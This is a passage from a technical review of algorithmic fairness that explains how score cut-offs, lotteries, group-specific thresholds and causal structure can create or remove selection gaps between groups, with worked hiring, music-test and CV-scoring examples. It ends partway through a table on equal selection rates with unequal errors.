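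The proof concerns outcomes rather than groups, but we can apply it to each group separately. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 75%, and D is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The best group-aware classifier then selects 79% of the first group and 99% of the second. So even with fair labels, less precise evidence for one group can lead to a 20-point gap in selection rates. If both base rates are 25%, the gap reverses, and the classifier selects 21% of the first group and 1% of the second.

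Leino and colleagues find no over-prediction at any D when the base rate is exactly one half, but this result depends on the symmetry of their bell curves. The example with 102 men and 102 women also had base rates of one half, but its scores were lopsided in opposite directions.

The pattern was also tested on four public datasets. Over-prediction was about two percentage points on breast cancer data, which had fairly strong features, and 12 points on drug use data, where the features were weaker and 78% of people were in the more common class. Imperfect training is a second cause of over-prediction. With little data, gradient descent, a common training method, gives weak features too much weight. If most of those features point towards one outcome, the model over-predicts it even when both outcomes are equally common. More data reduces this error. Removing the weak features also reduces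 it, often with no loss of accuracy.

In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) study models that estimate a voter's race from information such as name and address. The usual practice is to give each voter the most likely label, which with two classes is the same as a cut-off at one half. They prove that if the scores are calibrated, the share of people given any one label can exceed the true share by at most the model's mean absolute error, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true label, averaged over everyone.

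With two classes, the excess of yeses is at most the model's expected error. Someone with a score p of at least one half gets a yes, which adds 1 − p to the excess. The expected error for that person is 2p(1 − p), which is at least as large because 2p is at least 1. People who get a no can only reduce the excess. The excess equals the expected error when every accepted person scores exactly one half or one and every rejected person scores zero, so no smaller upper limit on the excess can be proved from the error alone.

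Better features lower this limit, but calibration alone doesn't remove the distortion. At the company that trained its program on sex, the scores were calibrated, yet the mean absolute error was almost exactly one half for each sex. The limits for the two groups therefore added up to nearly 100 points, and rounding contributed 98.

### Alternatives to a hard cut-off

The earlier hiring program, which had 100 male and 100 female applicants, can illustrate the drawbacks of other decision rules. Seventy-five applicants score 0.8 (50 men and 25 women), 75 women score 0.4 and 50 men score 0.2. The figures are averages, and "capable" means that the applicant would do the job well.

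| Rule | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy | Capable men rejected | Capable women rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept above 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 72.5% | 20% | 60% |
| Accept above 0.3 | 50 | 100 | 65% | 20% | 0% |
| Accept with a probability equal to the score | 50 | 50 | 62% | 32% | 44% |
| Accept above 0.5, plus 25 people at 0.4 by lot | 50 | 50 | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Accept above 0.5, but reject half of those men by lot | 25 | 25 | 65% | 60% | 60% |

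#### Keeping the score

When a decision can take any value, nobody needs to round the score to a yes or no. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of an insurer deciding how much to pay a customer. Dong and colleagues advise researchers to use scores instead of labels where they can, for instance when auditing lenders for racial disparities. Using scores loses no accuracy, and people with the same score get the same treatment.

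But a company must still either hire an applicant or not. If it passes the scores to a manager who interviews only people above 0.5, the manager has reintroduced the cut-off. Keeping the scores also does not change any gap in them.

#### Accepting people at random

A company can instead accept each person with a probability equal to their score. Ashurst and colleagues note that the gap in selection rates then matches the gap in scores. In the hiring-test example, men's and women's selection rates would differ by 1.2 points on average instead of 60. In the table, the selection gap disappears.

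Drawing labels at random in proportion to the scores causes more errors than using a cut-off. Someone who scores 0.8 gets the wrong label 32% of the time, compared with 20% under the cut-off, and accuracy across all 200 applicants falls by 10.5 points. If the scores are calibrated, the chance of an error for someone who scores p is 2p(1 − p), which can be nearly double the chance under the cut-off. Dong and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they labelled voters in North Carolina. The most likely label was right for 84.4% of voters, and a randomly drawn label was right for 77.6%.

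Most of that loss was avoidable. Dong and colleagues also chose all the labels together, so that the totals matched the sum of the scores with as few expected errors as possible. This gave an accuracy of 84.1%. They prove that when the totals matter as well as accuracy, such joint decisions are better than any rule that treats each person separately, except the rule that gives each person their most likely label, which remains the most accurate. In the hiring program, the scores add up to 100, but the cut-off selects only 75 people. Choosing the labels together would give the other 25 places to women with a score of 0.4, the same change that closed the selection gap in the previous section.

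The method won't always close a gap between groups. Matching the overall total fixes how many people the company selects, but not how many from each group. In the hiring-test example, the scores add up to half of the applicants and the cut-off already selects half, so joint matching would leave the 60-point gap unchanged. The company would have to match the totals for men and women separately, which requires knowing each applicant's sex. Joint decisions also make an applicant's result depend on who else applies.

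If decisions are randomized, people with identical scores can get different answers. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that this can be fairer than a fixed rule. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that a person with a slightly weaker claim to something scarce should still have a chance of getting it. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first ignores the second patient's claim. Jain, Creel and Wilson prefer a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim.

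Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objected that weighted lotteries can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. In a lottery for kidneys, for example, a patient with a 1% chance of survival might win against one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues answer this objection by limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, with places on a support programme for a quarter of the people. The share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year fell by only 0.8% when half of the places went to the highest scorers and the rest were given by weighted lottery to people near the cut-off. They didn't measure selection gaps between groups, so the test doesn't show whether the lottery makes groups more equal.

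They also point out that when many employers use similar models, a fixed rule may lead all of them to reject the same people, whereas separate lotteries give each person several chances. They would not use lotteries in criminal justice, because a defendant's case should be decided on its own facts, not by comparison with other defendants.

A lottery can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in the chance of selection. Many research funders accept the best proposals, reject the worst and hold a lottery with equal chances for those in the middle. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, studied existing lottery designs on data from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. They found that changing one review by one point could move an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose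 making the chance of selection rise in a straight line with the score, from zero below a lower threshold to one above an upper threshold. They prove that this comes close to the best possible trade-off between stability and the quality of the people selected. A flatter line is more stable but passes over the strongest candidates more often.

The slope also controls how much a group difference grows. For the company with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, a line that rises from a 0% chance at a score of 0.4 to a 100% chance at 0.6 would give women a 45% chance and men a 55% chance, a gap of ten points instead of 100. The same line would change nothing in the earlier hiring program, because none of its applicants score between 0.4 and 0.6. A line that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 would give women who score 0.4 a one-in-three chance, which on average produces the results in the fourth row of the table.

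#### Moving the threshold

A single threshold for everyone treats people with the same score alike, but it offers little control over the gap in selection rates. Lowering the hiring program's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 turns a 25-point gap in favour of men into a 50-point gap in favour of women. For this program, the only shared thresholds that produce equal selection rates are those that accept everyone or nobody. In the hiring-test example, a shared threshold also gives either a 60-point gap or the same answer for everyone.

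A classifier that selects groups at equal rates at one threshold can easily stop doing so at another, according to *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020), because the groups' scores may still have different distributions. Changing the threshold can also narrow one error-rate gap while widening another. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the threshold brought the gap in false positive rates close to zero and the gap in false negative rates close to 100 percentage points.

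*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, tested a method that tunes one shared threshold to balance fairness against accuracy. When the researchers gave fairness at least 70% of the weight, the method chose a threshold near 0.50 and essentially reproduced the original decisions. It could not improve further because that threshold was the only number it could adjust.

Setting a separate threshold for each group gives more control. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reviews proofs that the best rule with equal selection rates always uses such thresholds, and that equalised odds may also require some randomness. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, includes a tool that searches for these thresholds. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the tool is designed to meet the chosen fairness criterion exactly, but accuracy is often significantly lower.

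*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whether equal error rates are worth the trade-offs depends on the purpose of the decision. For a screening test that leads to further review, equal false negative rates may matter most. In a detention decision, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, so due process calls for equal false positive rates. When a physician applies one clinical score threshold to every patient, the score is useful only if it is calibrated.

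If groups have different thresholds, two people with the same score can also get different decisions because of their group. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises this objection and adds that, if the scores are calibrated, at least one group's decisions become less accurate. Reject-option methods, described in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), limit the unequal treatment by changing decisions only within a band of uncertain scores around the cut-off.

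When there are few distinct scores, even separate thresholds may not equalise selection rates. To select half of the men and half of the women in the hiring-test example, the company could accept all of the female maths graduates and use a lottery to accept 62.5% of the male maths graduates and 37.5% of the female statistics graduates. Accuracy would fall only from 51% to 50.4%, but a woman with a statistics degree would have a 37.5% chance of selection while a man with the same degree would have none. The lottery involves one kind of applicant from each sex, and *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) describes a class of rules that never need more than that.

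Predictive parity can require an even less appealing lottery. Benger and Ligett show how to find the most accurate rule that satisfies it, using calibrated scores, group membership and, where necessary, chance. The last row of the table shows this rule for the hiring program. It rejects half of the high-scoring men at random, which makes decisions about men exactly as unreliable as decisions about women. Selection rates and error rates also become equal, but 25 men lose their places and no additional women are selected.

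## Causal conditions under which a gap is introduced

Rounding can introduce a gap, but a model's scores can also favour men before anyone applies a cut-off, even when men and women have equal base rates. Ashurst and colleagues use causal graphs to work out when this can happen.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point. In the hiring-test example, sex influences the choice of degree, and the degree influences the test result:

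sex → degree → test result.

Another arrow runs from degree to the program's prediction, because degree is its only input.

Two variables in a causal graph can be statistically related only if an open path connects them. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Whether it is open depends on how the arrows meet and on which variables we already know.

The path from sex to the test result is open because men more often have maths degrees and maths graduates pass slightly more often. It closes once we know an applicant's degree, because their sex then doesn't help predict the result. A path through a common cause is also open until we know the cause. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) gives the example of age, which affects both how much people exercise and how healthy their hearts are. Exercise and heart health would therefore be related even if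 neither affected the other, but comparing people of the same age closes that path.

The rule is reversed when two arrows on a path point into the same variable, which is called a collider. The path is then closed until we know the collider or something it influences. Suppose a student's mark in an entry test for a music course depends on aptitude and also on sex, because the test is biased against women. Sex and aptitude are unrelated among students as a whole, but they are related among students with the same mark, because a woman who got that mark despite the bias probably has more aptitude than a man who got it. Knowing the mark, which is the collider here, opens the path sex → mark ← aptitude.

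Two variables are d-connected if there is an open path between them in the graph. If there is no open path, they are independent, however strong the influences in the graph are. The graph therefore shows which variables can be dependent, but not how strongly. A structural causal model adds the strengths by giving a rule that computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Many such models fit the same graph.

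### Introduced total variation

Ashurst and colleagues measure the gap that a model adds by its introduced total variation, or ITV. With E standing for an average,

ITV = |E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0)| − |E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0)|.

For yes-or-no predictions, this is the introduced gap defined earlier. The formula also works for scores and other numbers, such as salaries, where it compares the groups' averages. A positive value means the model introduced a gap, zero means it reproduced the gap in the labels, and a negative value means it reduced that gap. ITV doesn't measure the direction of a gap, so a model that turned a ten-point gap in favour of men into a ten-point gap in favour of women would have an ITV of zero.

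A badly made model can introduce a gap under almost any causal conditions, so the theorems concern optimal predictors, which have the lowest expected loss possible with the available features. If every optimal predictor has a positive ITV, successful training introduces a gap.

### The condition for any loss

A feature is requisite if, according to the causal graph, it could still carry information about the label once we know all the other features. Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph permits a situation in which every optimal predictor introduces a gap if and only if at least one requisite feature is d-connected to the protected attribute.

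One half of the proof uses the fact that an optimal predictor never needs features that aren't requisite. If none of the requisite features is connected to sex, a predictor that uses only those features has the same average output for men and women, so it cannot have introduced a prediction gap.

For the other half, they construct an example for every graph that meets the condition. Some of the constructions resemble the hiring test. Another starts with exactly fair labels, where 60% of each group has the favourable label. A feature reveals the label perfectly for the first group and carries no information about it for the second. Under zero-one loss, the best classifier selects exactly the 60% of the first group with favourable labels. Everyone in the second group has a 60% chance of a favourable label, so it selects them all. This creates a 40-point selection gap in favour of the second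 group. If the base rates were 40% instead, the classifier would select nobody from the second group.

The condition is easy to meet, because many useful features are related to sex or race. But meeting it shows only that some set of strengths for the causal effects would produce a gap, and the actual strengths may produce none.

### The condition for expected-label losses

Ashurst and colleagues call a loss P-admissible if it rewards a model for outputting the expected label, as squared error and cross-entropy do. With these losses, optimal predictors must introduce a gap only if the model does not receive the protected attribute and that attribute is still d-connected to the label given the features, meaning it carries information about the label that the features do not.

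For a person with features x in group a, the best score is E(Y | x). This equals E(Y | x, a) if the features include the group attribute or if the attribute adds no information about Y beyond them. In that case, averaging the scores over everyone in the group gives E(Y | a), the group's base rate, so the gap in average scores between groups equals the gap in the labels.

This is why the scores in the hiring test added nothing to the gap in the labels, because an applicant's degree blocks the only path between sex and the test result. The gap in the 60% construction also disappears under squared error, because everyone in the group with no useful information would score 0.6, and the other group's scores of 0 and 1 would also average 0.6.

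Ashurst and colleagues conclude from the theorem for these losses that supplying the protected attribute always removes the incentive to introduce a gap. Withholding the attribute does not guarantee a gap. The theorem gives a necessary condition but, unlike the theorem for any loss, does not establish whether that condition is sufficient.

### The music test

Ashurst and colleagues adapted their main example from Chiappa and Isaac. A music school wants to predict which students will pass the test at the end of a course, and the only input is whether they passed an initial test. Half of the women and half of the men have high musical aptitude. Regardless of sex, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass the final test. The initial test is biased because it passes all high-aptitude men but only 90% of high-aptitude women. It also passes 5% of low-aptitude students of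 either sex.

With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the average numbers are as follows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High aptitude, passed the initial test | 450 | 500 |
| High aptitude, failed the initial test | 50 | 0 |
| Low aptitude, passed the initial test | 25 | 25 |
| Low aptitude, failed the initial test | 475 | 475 |
| Passed the final test | 500 | 500 |

The labels are exactly fair, since 500 of each sex pass the final test. Of the 1,000 students who passed the initial test, 950 have high aptitude, so the best score for them is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Of the 1,000 who failed, only 50 have high aptitude, so the best score for them is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095.

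More men than women passed the initial test, 525 against 475, so the average score is 0.520 for men and 0.480 for women. The model has introduced a gap of 0.04 without any cut-off. If the school accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, it accepts 52.5% of the men and 47.5% of the women, a gap of five percentage points.

Both conditions for expected-label losses hold here. The model does not receive sex, and sex would add information about aptitude beyond the initial test result. Of the 525 women who failed that test, 50 have high aptitude, compared with none of the 475 men who failed. The initial result is a collider, and conditioning on it opens a path from sex through aptitude to the final result.

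*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a model predicts how arrogant people are from whether they hold a leadership position. Its predictions differ by gender even though men and women are equally arrogant. This can happen if gender and arrogance both affect who becomes a leader.

#### Supplying sex

If the model receives sex as a second input, its scores change.

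| | Number | Score without sex | Score with sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who passed the initial test | 475 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Women who failed it | 525 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Men who passed it | 525 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Men who failed it | 475 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| All women, on average | 1,000 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| All men, on average | 1,000 | 0.520 | 0.500 |

(The published table by Ashurst and colleagues gives 0.01 for men who failed, but this must be a slip. All of those men have low aptitude, and 5% of low-aptitude students pass the final test. The two averages are equal only with 0.05.)

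The gap in average scores disappears, as the corollary requires. Scores rise for women who failed the initial test and fall for men who failed it. They also fall slightly for women who passed, because high aptitude is slightly more common among the men who passed than among the women who did. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that able women who passed the initial test may find this unfair.

Most of the benefit goes to low-aptitude women rather than to the able women whom the initial test wrongly failed. Of the 525 women who failed, 475 have low aptitude, and the model raises all 525 scores equally because it cannot distinguish the two groups. The average score of low-aptitude women rises from 0.136 to 0.174, while that of low-aptitude men falls from 0.136 to 0.093. The average for able women barely rises, from 0.824 to 0.826, and is still about 0.08 below that of able men. The averages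 for the two sexes become equal because the model now overrates low-aptitude women relative to low-aptitude men.

Supplying sex as an input also doesn't change the yes-or-no decisions in this example. Everyone who passed the initial test still scores above one half and everyone who failed still scores below, so the five-point gap remains. In other cases, supplying the attribute can create a gap in decisions, as it did at the company whose only input was sex.

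The original version by Chiappa and Isaac uses numerical marks, which allow a model with sex as an input to correct the bias completely. Suppose the final mark equals aptitude, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the initial mark is aptitude plus half a point for men and minus half a point for women. With equal numbers of each sex, the best linear prediction without sex is 0.8 times the initial mark, and men's predictions are on average 0.8 points higher than women's. With sex as an input, the model subtracts half a point from men's initial marks and adds half a point to women's, and predicts every student's final mark exactly. This works because the bias is the same for every woman. In the pass-or-fail version, the bias affects one able woman in ten, and the data don't show which ones.

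Both versions count against fairness through unawareness, the idea that a model is fair if it does not explicitly use the protected attribute. The usual objection is that other features can reveal the attribute, but the blind model in the music test also errs because it cannot correct for a biased measurement without the student's sex as an input.

Supplying the attribute may not be an option, however. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that legal requirements often call for methods that don't explicitly use sensitive attributes. They mention the possibility of using the attribute only during training, in a constraint that enforces fairness, so that the finished model does not need it as an input. The corollary does not cover such a model, because it concerns models that receive the attribute when they make predictions.

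Including sex as an input also doesn't help when the labels are unfair. The model will then reproduce the gap in the labels, whereas withholding sex might have produced a smaller gap.

### Error rates and calibration

The earlier result that equal error rates rule out an introduced gap for yes-or-no labels follows from a short calculation. Let TPR be the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate, and FPR the false positive rate. If both are the same in each group, a group's selection rate is FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR), and therefore

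prediction gap = label gap × (TPR − FPR).

The multiplier is between -1 and 1, so the gap cannot grow. The proof by Ashurst and colleagues also covers scores between 0 and 1, provided the scores are independent of the group among people with the same label. Scores that don't meet this condition can still introduce no gap. In the hiring test, the scores introduce none, even though the men who pass have a slightly higher average score than the women who pass.

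A graph can meet the condition of the theorem for any loss and still rule out an introduced gap when the label is yes-or-no. Suppose the protected attribute affects the features only through the label (A → Y → X), and the model receives only X. The features are useful and connected to the attribute, so the graph meets the condition. But people with the same label have the same mix of features in both groups, so the error rates are equal, and with a yes-or-no label, equal error rates rule out an introduced gap. The theorem remains true because it also allows labels with more than two values.

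Calibration gives weaker protection, because a cut-off can still introduce a gap in the decisions, as it did in the hiring program with three test results.

Predictive parity does not rule out an introduced gap either. When it holds,

label gap = prediction gap × (base rate among the selected − base rate among the rejected).

Here the label gap equals the prediction gap times the multiplier, which is at most 1, so the prediction gap must be at least as large as the label gap. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that a classifier meeting this condition cannot reduce a gap but can introduce one. The hiring test meets the condition exactly, with a multiplier of 0.02 (51% minus 49%), so the cut-off made the gap 50 times as large. If the label gap is exactly zero, a classifier that meets the condition has no prediction gap unless its predictions are useless.

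A more general formula covers any number of groups and any kind of label. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when they are independent. Writing I(Ŷ; A) for the mutual information between predictions and group, and I(Ŷ; A | Y) for the same quantity among people with the same label,

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ).

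The left side is how much dependence on the group the model has added. The first term on the right is zero if equalised odds holds, and the second is zero if the predictions are equally reliable for every group. A model that slightly violates equalised odds can therefore add only a little dependence.

#### Four patterns of difference between groups

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal graphs to classify the ways groups can differ. Its four simple patterns show where the theorems apply. The last two columns assume yes-or-no labels and an optimal model that does not receive the protected attribute.

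| Pattern | What differs between the groups | Can the scores introduce a gap? | Can yes-or-no decisions introduce one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features, though people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable label | No | Yes |
| Outcome shift | The chance of a favourable label for people with the same features, though the mix of features is the same | No | No |
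| Label shift | The base rates, though people with the same label have the same mix of features | No | No |
| Presentation shift | The mix of features among people with the same label, though the base rates are equal | Yes | Yes |

The hiring test is a case of covariate shift. The music test has the statistical pattern of presentation shift, because equal shares of men and women pass the final test, but the women who pass are more likely than the men who pass to have failed the initial one. A disease that is equally common in two groups but has different symptoms in each would be another case of presentation shift.

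Pfohl and colleagues also find that if the model receives the attribute, the best possible scores are calibrated within every group under all four patterns, but error rates can still differ between groups under any of them. Equal error rates are guaranteed only under label shift, and only if the model does not receive the attribute. In the music test, men who pass the final test have an average score of 0.87 and women who pass have an average of 0.79, even when the model receives sex.

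They therefore argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable test of fairness when the data accurately represent populations that differ. They assume that accurate prediction for each group serves the purpose of the decision, but a student who failed a biased test might reasonably want more than an accurate prediction.

### Effects along particular paths

A gap in the overall figures can shrink while the model starts to penalise something harmless. Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a program that scores applicants' CVs. It learns from human reviewers' scores, and its only input is whether an applicant's degree is in maths or statistics. The reviewers value both degrees at 5 points but add one point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of maths graduates, and women make up 80% of statistics graduates.

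The prediction that minimises squared error for each degree is the average score that reviewers gave its graduates. For maths this is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, and for statistics it is 4.4. The program therefore scores statistics graduates, including men, 1.2 points lower than maths graduates only because more women study statistics.

With equal numbers of men and women and of each degree, the reviewers score men two points higher than women. The program's scores average 5.36 for men and 4.64 for women. The program penalises statistics, which the reviewers never did, yet its introduced total variation is 0.72 − 2 = −1.28, which looks like an improvement.

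A path-specific effect isolates this problem by measuring how an outcome would change if sex changed along some paths in the graph but not others. For the path through degree, this means giving men the degrees they would have chosen as women, while reviewers still treat them as men. Reviewers value both degrees equally, so their scores would not change, but the program's scores would fall by 0.72 on average. The path-specific introduced effect is the size of the effect on the predictions minus the size of the effect on the labels, here 0.72 − 0 = 0.72.

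This matters for auditors who judge discrimination separately for each causal path. In the Berkeley admissions case, the original analysis treated a direct effect of sex on admission as unfair and an effect through choice of department as fair. An auditor who applied the same reasoning to the CV program might approve it, because sex affects the scores only through degree, which is a legitimate criterion. But part of the reviewers' prejudice now affects the scores through degree.

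Methods that block unfair paths can have the same side effect. If a developer prevents sex from directly influencing the predictions, the model may recover some of the lost accuracy by giving more weight to degree.

The gap can arise even if reviewers aren't prejudiced. They might instead reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among men. If the program has data only on the degree, it will again mark statistics down, and a woman with a statistics degree and years of coding experience will score less than she should. If coding experience were recorded, the program could reward it directly.

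Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph allows every optimal predictor to have an introduced effect along a chosen set of paths if and only if one of those paths follows the arrows from the protected attribute through a requisite feature to the prediction. They leave open whether expected-label losses narrow this condition in cases like the CV program.

Plecko and Bareinboim analysed the Broward County, Florida, records behind the COMPAS dispute. They found that race had a statistically significant direct effect on the COMPAS scores but not on reoffending, which suggests that the scoring may have introduced that effect. "Direct" here means that the effect does not pass through the recorded offences and charges, so an unrecorded factor could also explain it.

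One remedy is to require each path to have the same effect on the predictions as on the labels. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), an earlier paper by Plecko and Bareinboim, does this by minimising squared error under the constraint that the direct and indirect effects match those on the labels. This is suitable when all the paths are legitimate. For the CV program, it would bring back the reviewers' direct penalty on women.

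The CV program needs a mixed rule, with no effect along the direct path and an effect of the right size along the path through degree. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that such a predictor does not always exist. When the forbidden path is the direct one, such a predictor exists only if the attribute and the legitimate feature do not interact in their effect on the expected label. For example, if reviewers gave men more credit than women for each year of experience, no predictor could ignore sex and also match the effect of experience in both groups. The CV example has no such interaction, and a program that gave every applicant 5 points would meet both requirements.

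### How often gaps arise

The theorems establish only that a gap is possible, so Ashurst and colleagues ran a simulation to see how common gaps are. They used PyCID, an open-source library for causal models of decisions, to generate random six-variable graphs with random probabilities. They sampled 1,000 models that met the condition for any loss and 1,000 that met the stricter condition for expected-label losses. Introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the first set under zero-one loss and in 16% of the second set under an expected-label loss. Changing the number of variables or the density of arrows made little difference.

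So in most of the random models where a gap could be introduced, it was negligible or absent. These percentages do not predict how often real classifiers introduce gaps, because real graphs and probabilities are not drawn at random. The threshold of 0.01 is also low, and the labels in the simulation did not have to be fair, so a model counted even if it only made an existing gap slightly larger.

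The theorems also don't cover problems that arise in training. Real models learn from limited data and may be too simple to represent the best predictor, so they can introduce a gap that no optimal predictor would. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) tries to account for these problems by modeling how the number of parameters, the penalty on complexity, the sizes of the groups and noise in the labels combine to amplify bias. When a graph fails the conditions, the theorems guarantee only that some optimal predictor introduces no gap. If there are several optimal predictors, another may introduce one.

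### Knowing the graph

Applying the conditions requires a causal graph. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that qualitative knowledge is often enough to draw one. For example, an auditor may know that ability affects both test scores and job performance without being able to measure ability, and can use this knowledge to assess a system that a company has not yet built or will not open to inspection. Such an audit can rule out an incentive to introduce a gap, but confirming one requires data. If the model's predictions are available, the auditor can calculate the overall introduced gap without a graph. Calculating path-specific effects usually requires a graph, and sometimes the exact rules of the causal model.

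*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) notes that causal graphs are often unavailable, though algorithms can infer them from data. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) warns that using data to choose a graph complicates any later statistical conclusion, and that unmeasured common causes can make path-specific effects impossible to determine.

Researchers have tried to avoid specifying a full causal graph. Plecko and Bareinboim only sort the variables into those that the protected attribute may influence and those that it does not. They must still assume that the data include the important common causes. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses a partly known graph over clusters of variables. On three standard datasets, its method had the best average accuracy and fairness of the methods compared, apart from two reference versions. However,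 measuring fairness on those datasets required detailed graphs from earlier papers, so the fairness result depends on those graphs being correct.

Later work has mostly extended the theorems or made them easier to use. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, found little research on when fair labels fail to produce a fair model, and called for further tests of fairness criteria. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) studied the common practice of balancing training data to remove unwanted relationships between features, outcomes and other factors. They identified conditions under which balancing produces a fair model, but also found many cases in which it does not, because changing the proportions in the data does not necessarily remove the corresponding influence from the causal graph. Balancing can also interfere with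 other remedies. The music school's data are already balanced, with equal numbers of men and women and equal pass rates in the final test, but the initial test is still biased.

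## What follows if the features are independent of the protected attribute

If the features are independent of the protected attribute, no blind classifier can have a selection gap in the population, although other kinds of unfairness can remain. This is consistent with the causal conditions in the previous section, which allow a selection gap only if some useful feature is related to the protected attribute. Liu and colleagues say that a classifier trained on fair labels can be unfair because its inputs "may be independent to the protected variables", but this explanation is wrong for selection rates.

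### Why independence gives equal selection rates

Features are independent of sex if every combination of feature values is as common among men as among women. A blind classifier accepts some combinations and rejects the rest. If S is the set of combinations it accepts, then for any group a,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(X in S | A = a) = Pr(X in S).

The first step holds because the classifier uses only X, and the second because X is independent of A. The last expression is the same for every group, so the selection rates are equal.

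*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for scores as well as decisions, provided that neither the classifier nor the cut-off uses the protected attribute. The proof assumes nothing about the labels or the training method, so a badly trained classifier would also select the groups at equal rates. Ashurst and colleagues note that the same is true of a classifier trained on labels that strongly favour men.

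If the features are nearly independent of the group, a blind classifier's selection gap must be small. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of people whose features fall in any given set. A blind classifier accepts one such set, so its selection gap cannot exceed this distance. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, show that the distance depends on how well someone could guess a person's group from the features. If the best possible guesser is correct for 55% of people, averaged over the two groups, the distance is 0.1, so no blind classifier can have a selection gap above ten percentage points.

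In the hiring example with high, middle and low test results, the features are far from independent of sex. Someone who guessed that everyone with a middle result was a woman and everyone else was a man would be right about all the men and 75% of the women. The average of these two rates is 87.5%, so the distance is 0.75. A classifier that used this test could have a gap of up to 75 points, though the most accurate one has a gap of 25.

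### What the claim gets right

Liu and colleagues' examples do not fit their explanation. In their four-person table, one of the two women has a high performance measure and neither man does, so the feature varies with sex. In their larger drawing, a smaller share of women than of men falls on the favourable side of the cut-off, so the feature varies with sex too. Whenever a blind classifier has a selection gap, its features must differ between the groups it was applied to.

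The claim makes more sense as a point about errors. If the features contain no information about sex, they cannot ensure that the classifier's errors are distributed fairly between men and women, so error rates can differ. But the same lack of information guarantees equal selection rates.

Liu and colleagues also argue that when labels are fair, features strongly correlated with the protected attribute will be poor predictors, so a model is less likely to use them. This is true of a feature that only records a person's sex, because sex alone does not help predict a fair label, but it is not true in general. The entry test in the hiring example reveals the sex of most applicants, yet it is the company's only useful predictor.

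### Chance in small samples

Even if the features are independent of the group in the population, selection rates can differ between groups among the limited number of people a company assesses. Suppose a classifier selects half of the population and the company applies it to n people from each of two groups. The gap between the groups' selection rates varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(0.5/n), which is about 0.29 with six people per group, 0.07 with 100 and 0.007 with 10,000.

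With six people per group, the classifier selects equal numbers from the two groups 23% of the time, and the selection rates differ by 50 percentage points or more about 15% of the time. With two people per group, a gap that large is more likely than not. The four-person table, which has two people per group, could therefore be a sample from a population in which performance is unrelated to sex. In that case, the gap would shrink towards zero as the company applied the same rule to more people.

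Real data contain similar accidents. Liu and colleagues divided several data sets into groups of people with the same explanatory attributes and measured the gap in each. In the German credit data, the worst group had five people. All three people on one side of the comparison were approved for credit and both people on the other were refused, a gap of 100 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the size of the group. Assigning the three approvals at random would produce the same result one time in ten.

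In the COMPAS data, the group with the largest gap between Black and other defendants had only 11 people. The tool rated seven of the nine Black defendants as likely to reoffend and neither of the other two, a gap of 78 points. If seven of the 11 had been given that rating at random, the chance that all seven would be Black is about one in nine. Because this was the largest gap among many groups, chance alone could easily have produced it.

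### Equal selection rates with unequal errors

Even in an unlimited population, a program can select two groups at the same rate and still make more errors about one of them. Suppose the program's only input is whether a job applicant has a certificate, and half of the men and half of the women have one. The certificate is strong evidence of whether a man is qualified but weak evidence of whether a woman is.

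| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have the certificate | 50% | 50% |
| Would do well, among those with the certificate | 90% | 60% |
| Would do well, among those without it | 10% | 40% |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
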